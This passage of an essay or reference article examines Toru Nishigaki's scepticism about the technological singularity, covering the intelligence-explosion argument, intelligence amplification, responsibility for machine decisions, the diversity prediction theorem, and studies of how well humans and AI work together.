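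All this is a good reason to distrust the figure of a billion, but some comparisons still make sense. A decathlon needs a points table because one athlete runs faster and another throws further, and a different table might produce a different winner. But an athlete who wins all ten events wins under any table. Similarly, a machine that did every kind of intellectual work better than the best people would have surpassed them at that work, however each kind was weighted. It would not have surpassed them at enjoying fish, but the prediction of a singularity does not require that.

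### A mind above humanity

The fifth chapter of *AI原論* discusses the religious reading of the singularity. Ishida includes this reading among Nishigaki's objections, but the detailed version that Yamamoto reports dates from 2018, so attributing the reading to the 2016 book would be unsafe.

Nishigaki argues that people in the West readily accept that a machine could attain absolute knowledge because of monotheism, by which he mainly means Christianity and its Jewish roots. He connects transhumanism, the movement to overcome human limits through technology, with three ideas: a single God created the universe by a plan; the plan is written in *logos*, or reason, so correct reasoning can discover it; and a chosen few interpret it for everyone else. He especially emphasizes the doctrine of the Trinity, which the Council of Nicaea adopted in 325, because it allows the human and the divine to meet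 in one person. Much later, Calvinists came to see worldly success as a sign that God had chosen someone. In Nishigaki's account, rich technologists have inherited the role of the chosen, and the singularity has become a new mystical story for the many who are poor.

Some of this fits Kurzweil well, since he expects people to overcome death and the whole universe to become intelligent. Dorobantu (2021), in *Why the Future Might Actually Need Us*, also finds in Kurzweil the idea that humanity's cosmic destiny is to create AI. But the paper criticizes that idea on theological grounds, so Christian thought can equally supply reasons to reject it. Nishigaki also points to the number of leading computer scientists with Jewish ancestry, including Kurzweil and Google's founders, but ancestry is poor evidence of where anyone's ideas come from.

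Japan is an awkward case for the thesis because few Japanese people are monotheists. More than 600 people attended the Tokyo summit, and Dentsu-ho reported that Saito urged them to start the singularity from Japan. Nishigaki could respond that the idea was imported, but it evidently still appeals to people without the religious background that is supposed to explain it.

Even a complete account of a prediction's origins would not show that it is false. In *AI vs IQ*, the philosopher Stephen Cave describes himself as a former sceptic about the singularity and says his doubts came largely from the quasi-religious awe around it. That awe is a reason to check the arguments more carefully, but it cannot replace checking them.

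The thesis is more persuasive as a warning about power. Nishigaki fears that companies will present AI as an independent mind and its output as an oracle, while people behind the scenes control it for their own benefit. Yamamoto's largely favourable review develops this point. Lenders already use AI to score customers, and courts use it to estimate whether an offender will reoffend. Such systems can reproduce the prejudices in their training data, and they do more harm when people treat the results as beyond question. Yamamoto also accepts that every AI system is heteronomous because people program it, but does not discuss what would happen if such systems began to improve one another.

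### The intelligence explosion

Researchers in Japan had been discussing that possibility before Nishigaki's book came out. Hiroshi Yamakawa, Yuji Ichisugi and Yutaka Matsuo started the Whole Brain Architecture study group in 2013 and turned it into a non-profit organisation in 2015. They planned to build a machine-learning module for each main part of the brain, such as the neocortex and the hippocampus, and to join the modules in the way the brain does, rather than copy its 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections one by one. The plan assumed that the brain divides into modules, that a learning program can do the job of each, and that human-like abilities emerge when they work together. Takahashi, who worked on the project, acknowledged that nobody had proved the approach would work.

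The economist Tomohiro Inoue expected it to produce general AI around 2030. He spoke at the same August 2016 event as Takahashi, a month after Nishigaki's book appeared, and conceded much of what Nishigaki says about life. According to Hitachi, which sponsored the event, Inoue said that such an AI would be an imitation and could not cross the "wall of life", so it would never be hospitable in quite the way people are. He thought it might still overtake people by learning from them, and he expected machines to replace some bartenders but not all. Because general AI could also take over almost any new job, he argued for a universal basic income.

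The argument for an intelligence explosion, which the British mathematician I. J. Good put forward in 1965, leads to the singularity from even weaker assumptions. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that is better at it than people can design a still better one. Tsukamoto wrote in 2015 that many people had imagined computers overtaking humans but had overlooked this next step, which he considered inevitable once computers had overtaken humans. The argument requires machines to be better than people at AI research, but not to have a human kind of intelligence or understand anything in Nishigaki's sense.

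Yamakawa's version also answers the objection about copying an imperfect brain. In an August 2015 interview in Dentsu-ho, *When artificial intelligence surpasses humanity, what will happen?*, he said that the first human-level AI would probably resemble a brain, but the systems it designed might not. He expected progress to speed up in stages while people were still involved, so the singularity would last years or even decades. He hoped for a "soft" singularity that people would notice only once it was over.

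Whether there is an explosion depends on how quickly the research gets harder. Suppose that people need 12 months to double an AI system's speed at AI research, and the system then takes over the research. If each doubling is no harder than the last, the next takes 6 months, the one after that 3, and the infinite series adds up to 24 months. If each doubling requires twice as much work as the last, the extra work cancels the extra speed, and every doubling takes 12 months. If it requires three times as much, the intervals lengthen to 18 and then 27 months. The philosopher David Chalmers held that a singularity requires a method for producing intelligent systems that can itself be extended to produce better ones. In *Will Modern AI Reach Singularity?*, Ishizaki and Sugiyama suggest that a language model would meet this condition if it became good enough at programming to teach itself to program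 better.

### Evidence and expert forecasts

OpenAI's proof of the local smoothing conjecture in October 2026 makes one premise of the intelligence explosion more plausible, because it shows that machines can do original research without understanding it in Nishigaki's sense. It also weakens the single-scale objection a little, since a proof is equally valid whether a person or a machine finds it. But the explosion also depends on how quickly AI research gets harder, which the proof does not show.

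Doubts about the date were common when Nishigaki wrote. At the Tokyo summit, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel gave the median of experts' predictions as 2040 for human-level general AI and 2060 for superintelligence, according to Dentsu-ho. The second date is fifteen years later than Kurzweil's, though Goertzel did not expect so long a gap. Markoff reported in April 2016 that most researchers thought machines would not make people obsolete for a long time, if ever. These forecasts predate today's language models, so they are better evidence of how reasonable Nishigaki's doubt was in 2016 than of the date itself. The experts' medians do not support his stronger claim that machines cannot get there at all.

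## Cooperation between people and machines, and how the book was received

Nishigaki's alternative to the singularity is intelligence amplification (IA), the use of computers to strengthen human thinking rather than replace it. The idea is about as old as AI. Ross Ashby, who built the homeostat, wrote about amplifying intelligence in 1956. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider reported that he had kept a record of his work and found that about 85 percent of his "thinking" time went on getting ready to think, for example on finding and plotting figures to compare them. He wanted computers to do this preparation, while people set the goals and judged the results.

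Nishigaki divides the work in much the same way. Computers search and sort large amounts of data, while people set the aims, judge what the results mean and take responsibility for the consequences. A doctor with a puzzling patient might use a computer to search a million records for similar cases, then decide with the patient whether a few more months of life are worth a treatment's side effects. Licklider thought the partnership might last only until machines could do the thinking alone, which could take 10 years or 500. Nishigaki considers it permanent because he believes that only living things can give anything meaning.

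According to Katsuya Yamamoto, *AI原論* (2018) closes by recommending AI as an "intelligence amplifier" that increases people's power to live. Yamamoto agrees completely and adds that researchers still have to work out how to use and introduce such systems.

SoftBank's failed sales assistant shows why that work is necessary. Nasuno reports that its developers intended amplification, with the system offering hints and the salesperson still deciding what to propose to the customer. But anybody could have thought of the hints, so the system amplified nothing. Many companies also had a different aim for their computers, efficiency. In a 2019 government survey on why Japanese firms collected and analysed digital data, 83.5 percent named efficiency and better operations, while 15.9 percent named new business. Greater efficiency can give employees more time to think, but it can also mean that firms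 employ fewer people.

### Responsibility for machine decisions

Nishigaki's main reason for keeping people in charge is that a machine cannot be held responsible for what it does. According to Yamamoto's summary of *AI原論*, Nishigaki considers compatibilism, the view that people are responsible for an outcome if they could have chosen otherwise. He thinks a program that follows its algorithm has no such choice, so a person must be responsible. But someone who receives advice over a network may not know whether it came from a person or a program, and an investor who loses money can blame the AI. When several people and programs pass a decision back and forth, it becomes very hard to tell who decided what. Nishigaki fears that the idea of responsibility could then collapse, and that powerful people would take advantage of this, for example by using automatic classification to disguise racial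 discrimination.

Yamamoto expects organisations to start using AI to avoid blame. If a bank turns down a loan application, for example, the loan officer can blame the score, the software company can point out that the bank chose the cut-off, and the bank's managers can say that the score reflects the data. All of them may be right, but the applicant still has nobody to argue with.

Yamamoto's worry also applies to freedom. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued in *The Affluent Society* that advertising creates some of the wants that producers then satisfy. Online shops now do this automatically by recommending products based on what each customer has looked at, so it is hard to tell how far a purchase was the customer's own decision. If such purchases became the norm, Yamamoto writes, economists could no longer safely assume that consumers choose rationally for themselves.

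A compatibilist could object to Nishigaki's claim that programs have no choice. A chess program compares many moves and would have played a different one if it had rated that move higher, which is roughly what some compatibilists require for a person to have a choice. To deny that the program has one, Nishigaki would have to rely on his argument that machines do not make their own rules.

Even if he is right about that, tracing the rules back to the people who wrote them does not always show who is responsible. The Keiso Shobo book on AI ethics, which borrows Nishigaki's 2008 idea of a "composite system" of humans and machines, discusses the stock market crash of May 6, 2010, when the Dow Jones average fell by more than 9 percent within minutes. Trading programs sold shares to protect their owners' money, and each sale led other programs to sell. Although people had written every rule, nobody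 had chosen the crash, and it happened too fast for anyone to step in. Those who ran the market as a whole were best placed to prevent it. In June 2010 American regulators approved automatic pauses in the trading of single shares whose prices moved too sharply.

The compatibilist test also counts against the popular remedy of having a person approve every decision. A reviewer who has ten seconds for each case, and no information beyond the machine's answer, can hardly choose otherwise. By Nishigaki's own standard, that reviewer's approval does little to establish human responsibility for the decision.

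### Collective intelligence

IA strengthens one person's thinking. Collective intelligence (集合知) is knowledge or judgement that many people produce together, and it can be better than what most of them would produce alone. Nishigaki wrote an earlier book about it, *集合知とは何か* (What Is Collective Intelligence?, 2013). The mathematics behind it is the diversity prediction theorem, which the American social scientist Scott Page popularised in *The Difference* (2007). It is safer to connect the theorem with Nishigaki's 2013 book than with the 2016 one.

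The theorem says that the squared error of a group's mean guess equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their guesses. If *sᵢ* is each person's guess, *c* the mean of the *n* guesses and *θ* the truth, then:

(*c* − *θ*)² = (1/*n*) Σ(*sᵢ* − *θ*)² − (1/*n*) Σ(*sᵢ* − *c*)²

Suppose three people guess the number of sweets in a jar as 500, 560 and 620, and the jar holds 540. The mean guess is 560, so the group is off by 20, and its squared error is 400. The individual guesses are off by 40, 20 and 80, so their squared errors are 1,600, 400 and 6,400, which average 2,800. The guesses differ from their own mean by 60, 0 and 60, which gives a variance of 7,200 / 3 = 2,400. Subtracting this variance from the average squared error gives the group's squared error, 2,800 − 2,400 = 400.

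The proof is short. Each person's error is the difference between the guess and the mean plus the difference between the mean and the truth. Squaring that sum gives the two squares and a cross term. The cross term averages to zero across the group because differences from a mean add up to zero.

Since a variance is never negative, the group's squared error can never exceed its members' average squared error. However, the group does not always beat its best member. The person who guessed 560 did as well as the group, but nobody could have known beforehand which member would do so well.

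Differences of opinion help much less when everyone errs in the same direction, which is the problem that ruined the *Literary Digest* poll. If all three people had guessed 100 higher, the variance would still be 2,400, but the average squared individual error would be 16,800 and the group's squared error would be 14,400.

The theorem also shows a conflict between the two halves of Nishigaki's proposal. Suppose all three people ask the same AI system and adopt its answer of 580. The average squared individual error falls from 2,800 to 1,600, but the variance falls to zero, so the group's squared error rises from 400 to 1,600. A tool can therefore amplify individual thinking and still damage collective intelligence. To avoid this, people could write down their own guesses before they consult the machine.

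The theorem applies only where there is a true value to find. A town deciding whether to close its school cannot settle the question by averaging opinions, because the residents disagree about what matters as well as about the facts. They have to talk to each other, and networks do not always improve such conversations. According to the Keiso Shobo book, people and technology together produced the songs and pictures that many fans created around the virtual singer Hatsune Miku, and they also produce the online mobs that hound a single person.

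### Two conditions for practical AI

In *The Conditions for Feasible AI Technology*, Nishigaki (2019) set out what a desirable society with AI would need. The first condition is a maintenance technology to cope with the errors that current AI will always make because it works statistically. The second is a reform of information education, so that schools teach social and life information as well as mechanical information. He warns that if people trust too much in the autonomy of AI, they will be reduced to mechanical data in an oppressive society without freedom.

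Nasuno's account of Musashi Seimitsu, a parts maker in Honda's group, illustrates the first condition. In 2018 the company developed a deep learning system to find defective gears, and by that autumn the system was as accurate as an experienced inspector. The project then stalled for two reasons. Quality assurance by AI had no precedent or clear standard, so carmakers were unlikely to approve the system on test results alone, and no one could say who would be responsible if it missed a defect and the car later injured someone.

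Nasuno attributes the trouble to a poor understanding of the errors that statistical methods make. But experienced inspectors also miss defects. The company lacked an accepted way to take responsibility for a machine's mistakes, like the one manufacturers already have for mistakes by their staff.

Dividing the work between machine and inspector solves only part of the problem. Suppose a system checks 100,000 gears, of which 100 are defective. It catches 99 percent of the defective gears and wrongly rejects 1 percent of the good ones, so it rejects 99 + 999 = 1,098 gears. An inspector then rechecks only those instead of all 100,000. But the one defective gear the system missed is among the 98,902 it accepted, and a random check of 1,000 of them has only about a 1 percent chance of finding it. People can judge only the cases the machine sends them, so somebody has to decide in advance how many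 misses are acceptable.

The second condition matters most when the data describes people. A school's records might show twelve days of absence both for a pupil who nursed a sick parent and for one who went fishing. The two entries are identical as mechanical information. A teacher who knows this will ask why each pupil was absent before acting on the number.

Nishigaki wrongly predicted that the boom would soon disappear without such conditions. Companies and the public took up generative AI from the end of 2022, although it still made errors and schools had hardly begun to teach information the way he proposed. His conditions still make sense as requirements for using AI well.

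### Do people and AI work better together?

Chess once seemed to be good evidence for IA. In 2005 two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament in which grandmasters also had computer help. Their skill was knowing which program to trust in which position. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner can add very little.

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

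Whether people and AI did better together depended largely on which was better alone. In sorting pictures of birds, people alone were right 81 percent of the time, the AI alone 73 percent, and the two together 90 percent. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73 percent of the time and people alone 55 percent, but together they reached 69 percent, less than the AI alone. People who know a subject well can also tell when the machine is wrong, while people who know less overrule it at the wrong times. Combinations of people and AI also did relatively better at creating things, such as text, than at making decisions.

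The AI systems in these experiments are now obsolete, so the averages are mainly of historical interest. Combining people and machines improved performance where people were better than the machine and worsened it where the machine was better. This pattern is more troubling for Nishigaki, because machines have since overtaken people at many more tasks.

In a similar example from medicine, Goh and colleagues (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024) gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose. Half could use GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, along with their usual reference works. Their median score was 76 percent, only slightly above the 74 percent scored by the doctors without GPT-4. The model alone scored 16 points higher than that second group.

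Relying on a tool may also weaken the skill people need to check it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres where doctors had begun to use AI to spot growths in the bowel. Before AI came into regular use, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of patients examined without it. Afterwards, the figure for examinations without AI fell to 22.4 percent. The study was not a randomised trial, so other changes could explain part of the drop. If the effect is real, amplification can gradually weaken the human judgement it depends on.

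These results concern accuracy, and Nishigaki could accept all of them. He also wants people to set the aims and answer for the outcome, and a more accurate machine does neither. An example shows how far people can keep those roles while a machine makes the decisions. Suppose a state starts a pilot in which an AI system issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, choosing only from a short list of treatments for the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, physicians review the decisions afterwards, and from then on they check a weekly sample.

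During the first stage, the pilot fits Nishigaki's proposal because a physician decides every case. From the 101st patient on, people still decide which treatments are on the list and how much to check, but patients may receive prescriptions before any doctor has seen them. How safe that is depends partly on how much the early stages can reveal. If the system prescribed wrongly for 1 patient in 100, independently each time, it would still have a 37 percent chance of making no mistakes with the first 100 patients, but a less than 1 percent chance of making none with the first 500. The first stage would expose a bad system but could easily miss a mediocre one. That may be an acceptable risk for acne creams, and the state can extend the first stage for more dangerous drugs.

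### Reviews and influence

Detailed criticism of the 2016 book is hard to find. Academic reviews of Nishigaki's work on AI from those years mostly concern other books. Katsuya Yamamoto reviewed *AI原論*. Yoneyama's two-page review in *Socio-Informatics*, *Toru NISHIGAKI. The Frontier of Fundamental Informatics* (2019), covers a book whose subtitle is the question of whether AI can live in its own world. Neither review shows what readers thought of the 2016 paperback.

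Nishigaki's academic influence comes more from fundamental informatics than from his popular writing on AI. The Keiso Shobo book, for example, takes its composite system from a 2008 work. He also found an audience in industry. Hitachi introduced its interviews with him by contrasting his calm view with the frenzy of the AI boom and with fears that machines would take people's jobs by 2045. The series title uses the same verb as the book's subtitle, *mikiwameru* (to discern).

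Nishigaki was not unusual among Japanese experts in doubting the singularity. Nasuno cites three others who doubted it for different reasons. The AI researcher Yutaka Matsuo believed that engineers could eventually reproduce human intelligence, but wrote in 2015 that deep learning was as far from machines that redesign themselves as the earth is from the sky. Noriko Arai argued in 2018 that computers can only calculate, and that mathematics can so far express only logic, statistics and probability. Arai thought nobody could build a true AI without first finding out how the brain turns what people perceive into something a computer could calculate. Naoyuki Nomura, who ran an AI company, wrote in 2017 that all existing AI was a tool, and that machines with self-awareness, motivation and a sense of responsibility would not arrive this century.

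Matsuo and Nomura based their judgements largely on the technology of the time, so new technology could change those judgements. Because Nishigaki's judgement rests on what a machine is, it is more distinctive and also harder for any later result to correct.

### *AI人類学* (2026)

Nishigaki returned to the subject in May 2026 with *AI人類学*, whose subtitle translates roughly as "Super-ethics in the Age of Generative AI". According to the contents listed in the National Diet Library's catalogue, the first chapter, on the arrival of the "brain-type computer", begins with big data as the origin of the third AI boom, then covers deep learning, large language models and the singularity hypothesis. Of these topics, only large language models are new since 2016. The second chapter is about the causes of Japan's digital defeat.

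The publisher, Kodansha, presents the book as a "third way" between simply affirming AI and simply rejecting it, for readers who can no longer live without AI. That description would also have suited *AI原論*, which dismissed the singularity but still recommended AI as an amplifier. Nishigaki's position has changed less than the circumstances. In 2016 he was advising a country where few companies used AI, whereas Kodansha now describes the spread of conversational AI as explosive and irreversible.
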